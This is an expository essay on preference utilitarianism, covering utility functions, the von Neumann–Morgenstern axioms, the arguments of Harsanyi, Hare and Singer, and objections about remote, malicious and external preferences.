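# Preference utilitarianism and the search for a consistent utility function behind human values

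## What preference utilitarianism claims and what a utility function is

Preference utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if it maximises the total satisfaction of preferences, with each person's preferences counting equally. It is a branch of utilitarianism, the tradition in moral philosophy that Jeremy Bentham made famous in the late eighteenth century. Preference utilitarians count people getting what they prefer as the benefit, where Bentham counted pleasure and freedom from pain. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher R. M. Hare developed two influential versions in the second half of the twentieth century, and Peter Singer defended the view for much of his career.

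A preference is wanting one option or state of affairs more than another. Wanting coffee more than tea is a preference, but just liking coffee is not. Such comparisons can't be added up without numbers, so preference utilitarians rely on a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred options.

### The parts of the theory

Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, split utilitarianism into three claims that a person could accept or reject separately. Consequentialism is the claim that one should choose actions by the states of affairs they bring about. Welfarism is the claim that the value of a state of affairs depends only on how well off the people in it are. Sum-ranking is the claim that this value is the sum of each person's welfare. Someone who judged every policy by how well off it left the worst-off person would accept the first two claims and reject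 sum-ranking.

What makes the theory *preference* utilitarianism is its account of being well off. The philosopher John Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, calls the account preferencism: of two states of affairs, the better one for a person is whichever that person prefers, and nothing else makes it better for them. Write u₁(x) for the number that shows how well state x satisfies the first person's preferences, u₂(x) for the second person's, and so on. The value of x is then

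W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)

and the right act is the one that leads to the x with the highest W. (Harsanyi divided the sum by n, which makes no difference as long as the population stays the same size.)

Suppose three neighbours share a yard. Ann and Bob would slightly rather have a lawn than a vegetable garden, and Carla badly wants the garden. The lawn scores 0.6 for Ann, 0.6 for Bob and 0.1 for Carla, while the garden scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The lawn wins a vote by two to one, but the garden has the higher total, 1.9 against 1.3. Equal weight means that a gain of 0.1 counts the same whoever receives it. It does not mean that people should end up equally well off, and Broome points out that the theory gives equality no direct value. The example also assumes that Carla's 0.9 and Ann's 0.5 are on the same scale, which a utility function alone does not guarantee.

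The calculation uses only those six numbers and ignores everything else about the three neighbours. Sen and Williams thought this a remarkably narrow view of a person, and compared individuals in the sum to petrol tanks in a study of national petrol consumption. Some utilitarians apply the sum less directly. In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi used it to choose general rules, such as when people may break promises, and then judged single acts by those rules. His version still needs the numbers, because it uses the sum to choose the rules.

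The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division of theories of wellbeing into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Preferencism is a desire theory. Broome gives the example of a father who wants his children to prosper after his death, and they do. A hedonist, for whom wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, has to say that their later success adds nothing to his life, since he never feels anything because of it. On an objective list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list, for instance, includes positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and the father's case would depend on whether his children's success falls under one of those headings. For a preferencist, their success is good for him simply because he preferred it and it happened.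 Broome uses the example against a confusion he finds among economists, who sometimes treat the satisfaction of a preference as if it were a feeling of satisfaction.

### How "utility" stopped meaning pleasure

For Bentham, utility was the tendency of a thing to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", which he took to be the same thing. W. S. Jevons brought this idea into economics in the 1870s. According to Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Jevons was one of the first to separate total utility from marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of a good, and this distinction let him state the conditions of market equilibrium in terms of prices and marginal utilities. But he still understood utility as a measure of happiness, and explained buying and selling as people's attempts to get as much happiness as they can.

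Vilfredo Pareto, and then John Hicks in 1939, reversed the order by starting from preferences and treating the utility function as a convenient mathematical summary of them. Harsanyi says economists liked the change because it freed them from a psychology in which people pursue only pleasure, and because it replaced something open only to introspection with something observable in public choices. He had reservations about the second reason, since people do not always choose what they really prefer. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to use a person's preferences among gambles to infer something about the distances between options as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits Frank Ramsey with the same suggestion in 1926.

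Many writers still use "utility" in its older sense, to mean a person's good. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome calls this a bad habit that leads to mistakes, and an unnecessary one, because English already has "good", "wellbeing" and "benefit". One such mistake, which bears directly on preference utilitarianism, is to think that people are better off by definition when they get what they prefer. This seems true if "utility" means both the number that represents someone's preferences and how well off that person is, but it is a substantive claim that many philosophers reject.

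### Stated, revealed, actual and informed preferences

Harsanyi describes a patient, Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron wants medicine B because he believes that B is the best. B would be quite ineffective against his type of pneumonia.

If a doctor asks Ron which medicine he would like and he answers "B", he gives a stated preference, which is what a person says they prefer or would pay when asked. If both bottles are on the table and he reaches for B, he shows a revealed preference, which is what a person's choices imply they prefer, if they choose what they prefer. The two can differ, since Ron might say "A" to please the doctor and take B when he gets home. Statements and choices are both evidence of his actual preference, the one he in fact has, which is for B. His informed preference, what he would prefer if he had and fully used all relevant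 information, is for A. Harsanyi calls an actual preference that disagrees with the informed one a mistaken preference.

Some economists hold that a preference is just a pattern of choice or a disposition to choose, a view they call revealed preference theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. If preference is choice, Ron automatically has a preference between any two things he could face, because he must end up with one bottle, the other, or neither. But he may have no preference between them if having one requires a judgement he hasn't made.

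Informed preferences are harder to identify than the other kinds because nobody can observe what a person would want under conditions that may never hold. Harsanyi called them theoretical constructs but argued that ethics and welfare economics should use them, since some actual preferences are badly mistaken. Most preferencists now idealise preferences in a similar way, so they want to maximise the total satisfaction of idealised preferences rather than of the preferences people state or act on.

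How much to idealise preferences is a separate question, and even Harsanyi's definitions vary. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he defined a person's "true" preferences as those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning and the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Hare, in the same volume, considered what people would desire if they were "fully informed and unconfused". A patient who knows every fact about a medicine but refuses it in a panic may pass a test that requires only information and fail one that also requires calm. A stricter test may therefore let an adviser depart further from what the patient asks for.

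### The four axioms

According to expected utility theory, a rational agent ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. This follows from four conditions on preferences, or axioms, together with some assumptions about simplifying gambles whose prizes are other gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state the axioms for "prospects", which include both sure outcomes and gambles. They explain the theory using a chooser who prefers bananas to strawberries, strawberries to apples, and apples to coconuts.

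- Completeness: of any two prospects, she prefers one or holds the two equally good.
- Transitivity: if she prefers a banana to a strawberry and a strawberry to an apple, she also prefers a banana to an apple. The same goes for "at least as good as".
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two others, with the same probability, does not change which of them she prefers. Since she prefers a strawberry to an apple, she also prefers an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut to an even chance of an apple or a coconut.
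- Continuity: if she prefers a banana to a strawberry and a strawberry to a coconut, then some gamble between banana and coconut is good enough to beat the strawberry, and another is bad enough to lose to it. No prize is so good, and no risk so bad, that the odds stop mattering.

A person's preferences can be complete if she holds two options equally good, but not if she is unable to rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. She does not think the two are equally bad. She has no ranking of them, so her preferences are incomplete. Real people sometimes break the axioms, and philosophers dispute whether a rational person has to obey them, but the construction of a utility scale assumes that they hold.

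If a person's ranking of a finite set of options is complete and transitive, numbering the options upwards from the worst gives a simple kind of utility function. Economists call these numbers ordinal. They represent only the order of the options, so averaging them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with two gambles, each with two equally likely prizes. The first gamble's prizes are numbered 2 and 4, and the second's 0 and 5, so the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But since only the order matters, one could just as well replace the 5 with 10, which gives the second gamble the higher average, 5, though the person's preferences are the same. To compare gambles, or to add one person's gains to another's, one needs numbers whose differences are also meaningful.

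### Building a utility number

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get such numbers from preferences among gambles. They assign 1 to the banana, the best fruit, and 0 to the coconut, the worst. The chooser then picks between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with some probability and a coconut otherwise. She takes the gamble if the probability of a banana is 0.9 but keeps the strawberry if it is 0.2. Given the axioms, she finds the two equally good at some probability in between. There is only one such probability, because between two gambles with the same two prizes she always prefers the one that makes the better prize more likely. If that probability is 0.6, the strawberry's utility is 0.6. For someone who found the strawberry only as good as a 0.1 chance of a banana, its utility would be 0.1, close to the coconut's.

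Suppose the same procedure puts the apple at 0.3. The numbers now do two jobs. They give the order correctly: the strawberry is as good to her as a 0.6 chance of a banana, the apple only as good as a 0.3 chance, and she prefers the better chance. They also allow averaging. Take a coin toss that gives her a strawberry on heads and an apple on tails. Replace each fruit by the banana-or-coconut gamble that she holds equal to it, a swap that depends mainly on independence. Her overall chance of a banana is now

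0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

so the utility of the coin toss is 0.45, which is also the average of the two fruits' utilities. Nobody had to assume that she averages anything in her head. The averaging comes out of the ordinary rules for multiplying and adding probabilities, once she treats equally good prospects as interchangeable.

Utilities on this scale can also be above 1 or below 0. Suppose she likes grapes more than bananas, and values a banana the same as a 0.8 chance of grapes and a 0.2 chance of a coconut. With the banana at 1 and the coconut at 0, the grapes must be at 1/0.8, or 1.25. If she also values a coconut the same as a 0.2 chance of a banana and a 0.8 chance of a lemon, the lemon must be at −0.25.

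Nothing about bananas made them worth 1. One could as well have put the coconut at 1 and the banana at 5, and every other number would have followed:

| Fruit | Coconut at 0, banana at 1 | Coconut at 1, banana at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grapes | 1.25 | 6 |
| Banana | 1 | 5 |
| Strawberry | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Apple | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Coconut | 0 | 1 |
| Lemon | −0.25 | 0 |

Each number on the right is four times the number on the left, plus one. Any positive multiplier and any added constant would work, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both work for temperature. This means that only some statements about utility are meaningful. The strawberry's number is twice the apple's on the left but only about one and a half times the apple's on the right, so "she likes strawberries twice as much as apples" has no meaning here. But the step from apple to strawberry is three quarters the size of the step from strawberry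 to banana on both scales, and that reflects a fact about her preferences.

The choice of zero and unit makes no difference when a utility function describes only one person, but it can when a theory adds up different people's utilities. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten, they represent her preferences exactly as well as before, but her preferences now determine nearly every decision about the yard. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem derives a sum of utilities from the axioms and a principle of respecting what is better for everyone, but it does not specify how large each person's unit should be.

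Utility in this sense also does not explain why the chooser takes the strawberry over the apple, since the strawberry has the higher number only because she prefers it. Harsanyi argues that in economics generally, preferences explain behaviour, and that economists could restate their theories without the word "utility", though less conveniently. The chooser maximises her utility if her preferences satisfy the axioms and she acts on them, so she need not be selfish. A mother who gives up a great deal for her children may be maximising a utility function in which their happiness ranks above her own comfort.

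Writers disagree about whether the numbers measure how much good an option does her. A cautious person might give up a strawberry only for a very high chance of a banana. The strawberry would then get a high number because she dislikes gambling, not because she is especially fond of strawberries. Harsanyi, in the essay in Sen and Williams, took the view that a person's willingness to take risks for something is a good sign of how much it matters to them. His example was someone who risks his life to escape a despotic government that had tried to shut him out of university. Broome regards the question as open.

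Turning this formalism into a usable moral theory raises two further questions. The first is whether morality should aim to satisfy preferences rather than promote, say, happiness or a list of goods. The second is whether people's preferences are complete and consistent enough for one utility function to represent them. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the other. For example, Ann's preferences might fit all four axioms and still give nobody a reason to satisfy them.

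## The case for judging acts by the preferences they satisfy

### Wanting the real thing

Harsanyi's case for satisfying preferences starts with his view that the older utilitarian aim of promoting happiness is too narrow. People want pleasant experiences, but they also want success, respect and other people's love, and they want to have these things, not just believe they have them. Two men might feel equally happy in their marriages, one because his wife loves him and the other because his wife is good at pretending. Their experiences may be exactly alike, yet nearly everyone would rather be the first man.

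Harsanyi also argued that many desires do not aim at pleasure. A football fan enjoys her team's victory only because she already wanted the team to win, so her pleasure can't explain why she had the desire. Parents who make sacrifices for their children may enjoy doing so, but they mainly do it to help the children. If people acted only for their own happiness, nobody would be truly altruistic, and Harsanyi found that absurd. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, adds the case of a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling.

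These examples support preference utilitarianism only if preferencism is also true, and hedonists reject preferencism. Hedonists can agree that parents want their children to do well for the children's own sake, and still say the same thing about these parents as they say about Broome's father. Harsanyi treated hedonism as a claim about both people's motives and their wellbeing, and his examples count mostly against the claim about motives.

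In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that stimulates a person's brain while she floats in a tank, giving her whatever experiences she has chosen. If she chose the experience of writing a great novel, she would believe that she was really writing it. Nozick thought that we would not plug in for life, because we want to do things and to be a certain kind of person, and in the tank we would only seem to. If only experience mattered to how well a life goes, it would be hard to see why anyone would refuse.

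Hedonists can reply that people may refuse to plug in because they worry that the machine will break down, because their families need them, or because they are attached to the life they have. To test for attachment, one can ask someone to imagine that she has been in the machine all along, and whether she would leave it for a real life she knows nothing about. If she would rather stay, her refusal to plug in probably had more to do with familiarity than with reality. Hedonists can also borrow Harsanyi's remark that basing a life on false beliefs is dangerous because they lead to bad decisions. People who hate being deceived will therefore tend to be happier, so we should expect to find this hatred even if happiness were the only thing good for them.

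These replies make the refusal weaker evidence that contact with reality is good for everyone, but preference utilitarians don't need it to be. They can say that the machine is good or bad for someone who knows all about it depending on whether that person wants it. Hare said something similar about a pleasure machine that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart had imagined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he thought it an advantage of his theory that it could give weight to whether people prefer the machine to ordinary pursuits.

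Counting preferences instead of pleasure can also change the conclusion in a case from Liberty Fund's *Utilitarianism*. A man who loves shaving off other people's eyebrows finds a coma patient alone. The patient will feel nothing, the eyebrows will grow back, and nobody will ever know. If only pleasure counts, the shaving seems to make things better. But the patient presumably still has a preference that strangers leave her body alone, even while unconscious, and a preference utilitarian can weigh it against the man's. On this view, the shaving is wrong only if her preference is stronger than his.

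### Authority over one's own life

Harsanyi's other argument is about who gets to say what is good for a person. He thought it morally unacceptable to ask a competent adult to live by other people's values. He also thought it unjustified, because anyone who judged another person's interests by an outside standard would have to show that this standard was better, and he could not imagine the logical structure of such an argument. He concluded that the only acceptable standard for a person's interests is that person's own informed preferences.

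Harsanyi illustrates this with Peter, a young man who could become either a mathematician or a historian. Peter has an outstanding talent for abstract reasoning, but he is more interested in how people behaved in the past, so he chooses history. A friend might rightly tell him that he has overrated his ability as a historian, that his interest will fade, or that he won't find a good job. If Peter came to believe any of these things, he would have reasons of his own to reconsider. But the friend might instead say that Peter chose wrongly because mathematics is intrinsically more valuable. Peter has no desire to choose a career on that basis, and Harsanyi could not see how anyone could rationally argue that he should.

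The philosopher T. M. Scanlon disagreed. He held that a person's wellbeing depends on "substantive goods" such as friendship and knowledge, and that people desire these goods because they understand their value. In reply, Harsanyi imagined solitary creatures that don't want company and can't enjoy it. Friends might be useful to them, but friendship in itself would have no value for them, so he inferred that its value for humans comes from human desires. The example is less decisive than he thought. A hedonist could say that friendship is worthless to these creatures because they can't enjoy it, and Scanlon could say that different things are good for different kinds of creature.

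Harsanyi used drug addiction as a test case for his theory. An addict may want to stop because the drug is ruining his health, work and family life, and want to continue because he enjoys it and dreads withdrawal. Suppose he thinks it over carefully, decides he would be better off without the drug, and goes to a doctor for help, but keeps giving in to the urge. Harsanyi says the addict's informed preference is to stop. His desire for the drug may be stronger in that he feels it more intensely and usually acts on it. But if he could choose which desire to have satisfied, he would choose the desire to stop, and this is what Harsanyi means by a preference. If the addict had thought just as carefully and decided to continue, Harsanyi would have accepted that as his informed preference too.

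The philosopher Richard Brandt had proposed a different test. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly imagines the consequences of satisfying the desire and of not satisfying it. An addict's craving might well survive this. Harsanyi objected that the addict would then have to accept the result of a psychological procedure over his own judgement about what was best for him.

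In Harsanyi's theory, a preference must be both well informed and genuine to count. He describes two kinds of "spurious" preference, which he thought should not count at all. Some people with a compulsive disorder wash their hands extremely often. They do this partly by choice, but Harsanyi says the compulsion runs against what they truly prefer. Other people pretend to have a fashionable taste until they believe they have it. Someone might go to the opera for years this way without ever liking it.

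A hand-washer who wishes he could stop is easy to classify, since he rejects the preference himself. Harsanyi had more trouble with John Rawls's example of a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass. Harsanyi attributed the counting to psychological disturbance, arguing that this explanation becomes more plausible the more pointless and incomprehensible a behaviour seems. But the counting seems pointless to other people, not to the man himself. If he is calm, well informed and sure that this is how he wants to live, then Harsanyi has judged him by the kind of outside standard he said nobody could justify.

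Working out a person's informed preferences also involves other people's views. If most knowledgeable people value friendship highly and one man takes no interest in it, Harsanyi thinks it reasonable to assume that the man would value it too if he knew more, unless something prevents him from benefiting from it. An observer also has to rely on his own beliefs about the facts, so two observers with different beliefs can attribute different informed preferences to the same man. The man himself, going by his own beliefs, will see no gap between his informed and actual preferences.

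Even when someone's informed preference is known, Harsanyi would allow coercion only to prevent utterly intolerable damage to the person or serious damage to bystanders. But he thought people could refuse to help, and he saw no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink.

### Hare's argument from changing places

Tomasik describes preference utilitarianism as basically the Golden Rule. He ultimately wants his own preferences satisfied, which is not always the same as being made happier, so he thinks he should do the same for others. Hare tried to derive a similar conclusion from the meaning of moral words. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he described a man, B, who is owed money by A and owes money to C, in a country where creditors may imprison their debtors. B can decide to put A in prison. But if he says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle under which C ought to imprison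 him, which he is unlikely to accept.

Hare gave the full argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981). *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (Rabinowicz, 2009) sets it out with an example. A teacher would like to cycle to the office on a beautiful day, but two students, John and Mary, are already waiting there and would rather he drove. On a single scale, which Hare assumed could measure all their preferences, the teacher's preference for cycling has a strength of +4, John's is −3 and Mary's is −2.

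1. A moral judgement prescribes the same thing for all exactly similar situations, whoever occupies which role. If the teacher ought to cycle, then it must also be right for someone to cycle while he waits in John's place, or in Mary's.
2. To make the judgement properly, he therefore has to imagine being John and being Mary, with their beliefs, characters and desires as well as their circumstances.
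3. If he fully knows what he would prefer in John's place, he will now have a preference, in the same direction and equally strong, about what should happen to him in that place. The same goes for Mary's.
4. He now has three preferences of his own, and weighs them as he would any other conflict among his wishes. Since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, he ought to drive.

The result matches the preference utilitarian's sum, although the teacher never set out to maximise anything.

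Step 3, which Rabinowicz, following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, calls Conditional Reflection, goes from the teacher's knowledge that John hates waiting to a preference of his own not to be kept waiting if he were John. Hare thought that the preference followed from the knowledge because of what "I" means. He argued that thinking of the person in John's place as "I" partly consists in wanting that person's preferences satisfied.

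Rabinowicz objects that people don't always want what they would want in the situation they imagine. Someone may know that he would want to cause pain if he were a sadist, and still not want now to cause pain in that case. Rabinowicz suggests that Conditional Reflection needs qualifying, and that it may be a requirement of rationality rather than true by definition. But if people had to adopt only the preferences they approved of, their own values would decide whose preferences counted, which Hare wanted his argument to avoid.

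The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related difficulty using the example of Napoleon, who badly wanted to win at Waterloo. If imagining oneself as Napoleon means siding with him completely, nobody could prescribe that people like Napoleon should lose. Hare needed a weaker kind of identification that gives Napoleon's wishes some weight, but no more than anyone else's. But that assumes the impartial weighing he was trying to derive, and it is unclear how the meanings of "ought" and "I" could establish it.

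Zeno Vendler questioned whether "I am Napoleon" describes a possible situation. In his view, a person who imagines being Napoleon is imagining the actual world from Napoleon's point of view. Hare replied that a world in which he was Napoleon would be a different world from this one, even if it had all the same general features. Rabinowicz argues that Hare's argument fails on either view. If Vendler is right, John is simply another person, and the teacher's concern for himself gives him no reason to adopt John's preferences, so step 3 fails. If Hare is right, the teacher's three preferences are about three different situations and don't conflict. Cycling to work today satisfies his preference about the actual situation and frustrates nothing he wants for the imaginary ones, so he has nothing to weigh at step 4.

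Hare tried to reach a single prescription by extending one preference to all the situations and seeing whether it still prevailed. This works with two people. With three, the teacher's preference (+4) is weighed against John's (−3) in one imagined situation and Mary's (−2) in the other, and it outweighs each separately. The teacher therefore ends up cycling, although the two students' preferences together outweigh his. The philosopher Ingmar Persson proposed that the teacher should pretend not to know which person he is, but Hare did not want moral reasoning to rest on pretence. Hare offered a different solution in 1989, which Rabinowicz finds quite unsatisfactory.

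Rabinowicz and his colleague Bertil Strömberg proposed another repair. The teacher has to replace his three preferences with one that is the same for every situation, and they suggested that he change them as little as possible. If he measures the change by ordinary straight-line distance, the closest uniform preference is the average, −1/3, and he drives. But he could instead add up the sizes of the separate changes, and then the closest preference may not be the average. For preferences of +6, 0 and −3, the average is +1, which favours the act, while the closest preference on the second measure is 0, which is neutral. Rabinowicz admits that he can't explain why straight-line distance should be the right measure. So even if we accept Hare's account of "I", the utilitarian sum depends on a choice of measure that the meaning of "ought" does not determine.

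Hare also had to deal with fanatics, his term for people who would accept terrible treatment themselves for the sake of an ideal. In *Freedom and Reason* he conceded that his argument did not work against them. Later he counted an ideal as one more preference, weighted by how strongly people hold it. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he accepted that a Nazi's wish to be rid of Jews would have to prevail if it were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong. Anyone can still avoid his conclusion by making no moral judgements.

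### Singer's route from equal consideration

Peter Singer, who had studied under Hare at Oxford, reached a similar view with a simpler argument in *Practical Ethics* (1979). He said that thinking ethically means taking a universal point of view, from which people's interests cannot count for more just because they are their own. Equal interests must therefore get equal weight, whoever has them. If people's interests are what they prefer, it seems to follow that one should do whatever best furthers the preferences of everyone concerned. Singer's argument needed no theory of what "I" means, and he did not claim it proved utilitarianism. He regarded utilitarianism as the position people reach first when they extend self-interested reasoning to everyone, and thought those who want further moral principles should give reasons for them.

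Giving everyone equal weight does not lead directly to maximising the total, since someone could claim to do it by always helping whoever is worst off. In the same essay, Hare argued that equal weight does require maximising the total, because equal benefits have to count equally. He expected the results to be fairly equal in practice, because an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and because inequality causes envy and hatred.

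Singer included animals, since a being's species makes no difference to how much it wants to avoid pain, and it can want this without language or a concept of itself. Tomasik imagines a universe containing only a mouse in pain, and argues that the pain matters to the mouse even though it can't form the thought "I wish this would stop".

Killing is different, because wanting to go on living requires some idea of a future. Singer used "person" for a rational and self-conscious being, one aware of itself as existing over time. Killing a person who wants to live frustrates that preference, even if the death is painless and nobody else finds out. Killing a being that is conscious but not self-conscious frustrates no such preference. Singer thought it could still be wrong, because it causes suffering or prevents future pleasure, but that creating another equally happy animal could in principle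 make up for the lost pleasure. He did not think persons were replaceable in this way.

Singer counted chimpanzees as persons but not newborn babies, who have no conception of their own future. So he concluded that killing a chimpanzee could be worse, as far as the victim is concerned, than killing a human being who is not a person. Many critics took this as a reason to reject his premises. Singer later gave up preference utilitarianism for hedonistic utilitarianism.

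### The satisfied preference and the thing preferred

In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) disagree about what a preference utilitarian should call valuable in itself. Jan Österberg defends the satisfaction reading, on which it is the satisfaction of a preference. Wlodek Rabinowicz defends the object reading, on which it is whatever people prefer. For example, someone who wants the rain forests to survive wants that outcome rather than the satisfaction of a preference, and on the object reading the forests' survival is what is valuable.

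In everyday cases the two readings lead to the same choices, because saving the forests also satisfies the people who want to save them. They differ in an example of Rabinowicz's that McNaughton and Garrard (1996) discuss, in which we want the rain forests to survive even in circumstances where nobody, ourselves included, would still care about them. In those circumstances, leaving aside the animals that live there, the forests' survival has no value on the satisfaction reading, since it satisfies nobody's preference. On the object reading it is still valuable, because our actual preferences determine what is valuable even in a world where nobody shares them.

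Rabinowicz and Österberg trace the readings to two ideas of impartiality. A detached spectator wishes everyone well without necessarily sharing their preferences, so he cares that those preferences are satisfied, whatever they are. A participant imagines himself in each person's position and takes on their preferences, as Hare's teacher does, so he wants the things they prefer. McNaughton and Garrard find the second connection plausible but not the first. Even a fully detached spectator may not know whether people do well by getting what they want or by having, say, friendship and knowledge. They think a more obvious source of the satisfaction reading is the utilitarian concern with welfare, combined with the view that welfare consists in getting what one prefers.

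McNaughton and Garrard deny that the object reading is a kind of utilitarianism, since it allows a world to be valuable when nobody in it is better off. Van Roojen (1996) has the same doubt but suggests a version that would avoid it, in which things are good for people because those people want them. What is valuable in another world would then depend on the desires of whoever lives there, and forests that nobody cared about would have no value. The same choice arises in theories of what is good for a single person, and *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (van Weelden 2019) argues that it has real consequences there too.

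The readings can also imply different actions. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke points out that one can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world, and argues that the second sometimes seems morally right. Suppose a government can either stop loggers from clearing a forest or give the people who love the forest a drug that makes them want it cleared. If the new preference is as strong as the old one and nobody minds taking the drug, everyone ends up equally satisfied either way, so the satisfaction reading gives the government no reason to prefer either policy. On Rabinowicz's reading, the government should stop the loggers, because the forest is what people value.

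## Objections that satisfying preferences is not the same as doing good

### Preferences about distant events

Someone who wants the rain forests to survive may get her wish without ever hearing about it, and it is hard to see how that makes her own life better. Parfit (1984) raised the same doubt in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. He imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal and coming to want strongly that the stranger recover. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never finds out. On the theory that satisfying any of a person's desires makes their life go better, the recovery improves Parfit's life. He found this implausible enough to reject the theory. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* discusses an even more remote case from Shelly Kagan, in which someone wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and it is.

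Parfit considered the Success Theory, which counts only a person's preferences about their own life. On this theory, if Parfit wants a sick stranger to recover and she does, her recovery does not benefit him. But if he strongly wants other people not to deceive him, it is bad for him when they do, even if he never finds out.

It is hard to tell which preferences are about one's own life. Parfit imagines himself as an exile who can't get news of his children. He argues that he can't turn a preference about them into one about himself by saying that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. He compares this to saying that Confucius changed when Parfit cut his own cheek while shaving. It became true of Confucius that he had lived on a planet where someone later cut that cheek, but nothing happened to Confucius. In the same way, an avalanche that kills one of the children does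 not make the exile's own life worse. But suppose he worked hard to bring his children up well, and their lives go badly partly because of his mistakes. He has then failed at something he cared about, so on the Success Theory his life has gone worse, even if the children's troubles begin only after his death.

On this theory, Broome's father benefits from his children's prosperity only if he had something to do with it. How much he must have done is unclear. If Parfit had given the stranger a pound towards his treatment, the recovery might count as a small success of Parfit's, but it would be odd if giving a pound determined whether the recovery affected Parfit's wellbeing.

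The philosopher Mark Overvold argued in 1980 that if a person's good is whatever she prefers all things considered, nobody can knowingly and willingly sacrifice her own good. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends gets what he most prefers, so on this view he benefits overall. The Success Theory, which counts only preferences about one's own life, avoids this result if he simply wants his friends to live. But he may also want to be the one who saves them, which is a preference about his own life. If that preference is strong enough, his death still counts as a benefit to him.

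Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, treat the restriction to self-regarding preferences as a standard repair, though they say that exactly where to draw the line is subtle. Preference utilitarians who adopt it may act against people's wishes. Suppose a woman would rather see £100 go to a malaria charity than receive it. Her self-regarding preferences favour having the money, so a utilitarian who counted only those would give it to her even though she had asked him not to. Harsanyi doubted that a special rule was needed, because a sensible person would give very low priority to events in remote parts of the universe. His reply may handle the example of the atoms, but the wish for the stranger in Parfit's example is both strong and sensible.

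*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* proposes instead that an event benefits a person only if he is aware of it while he wants it, so neither the unknown recovery nor the number of atoms benefits anyone. This is easier to apply than a test of which desires are about one's own life. But preference utilitarians would lose some of what they gained by rejecting hedonism. Broome's father would not benefit from anything that happens after his death, and the coma patient presumably is not harmed when the man shaves off her eyebrows.

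### Preferences about what other people get

In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social total, even when they were well informed and genuine. Without such a rule, the total can favour cruelty. Suppose torture lowers a man's utility by 100, and 2,000 strangers each gain 0.1 because they want it to happen. Together the strangers gain 200, so the torture raises the total. Hare argued that no actual fanatic has a desire strong enough to outweigh the harm to others, but this is less reassuring when many people each have a mild preference.

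Harsanyi justified the exclusion by saying that utilitarian duties rest on general goodwill and human sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. In his view, the malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality should not be counted. This explains why a sympathetic person might refuse to help a sadist, but it does not follow from preferencism. If a sadist is better off when he gets what he prefers, goodwill towards him is some reason to give it to him. To give his preference no weight at all, Harsanyi has to judge that it isn't worth satisfying however strong it is, and adding up preferences can't produce that judgement. He wrote in a footnote that a really satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward for utilitarians.

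It can also be hard to tell which preferences to exclude. A nurse may want her hospital to cut a colleague's pay because she envies him or because she thinks his pay is unfair.

Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), objected to counting a wider class of preferences. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own share of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about other people's shares. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who don't swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Each swimmer then benefits from a non-swimmer's preference as well as his own, which Dworkin called double counting. Racist preferences are a more serious case. If many healthy people want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than to a black patient who needs it more, the black patient may lose it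 because of what they think of him.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody in the town counts twice. The swimmer and the admirer each have one preference, so leaving out the admirer's would mean not counting him at all. Hart seems right about the arithmetic. Dworkin can still say that how much a person gets should not depend on how highly others think of him, but then he is relying on a principle of equality rather than correcting a mistake in the sum.

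Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that preferences about other people can also conflict with a very modest kind of liberty. A prude and a libertine have one copy of a shocking book. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than let it go to waste. If each man decides for himself whether to read it, the prude won't and the libertine will. But both would rather the prude read it, and a preference utilitarian who counts everything they want must agree. One who counts only what each man wants for himself can leave the book with the libertine. However, Sen and Williams point out that giving personal preferences extra weight means giving up welfarism, and so utilitarianism as they define it.

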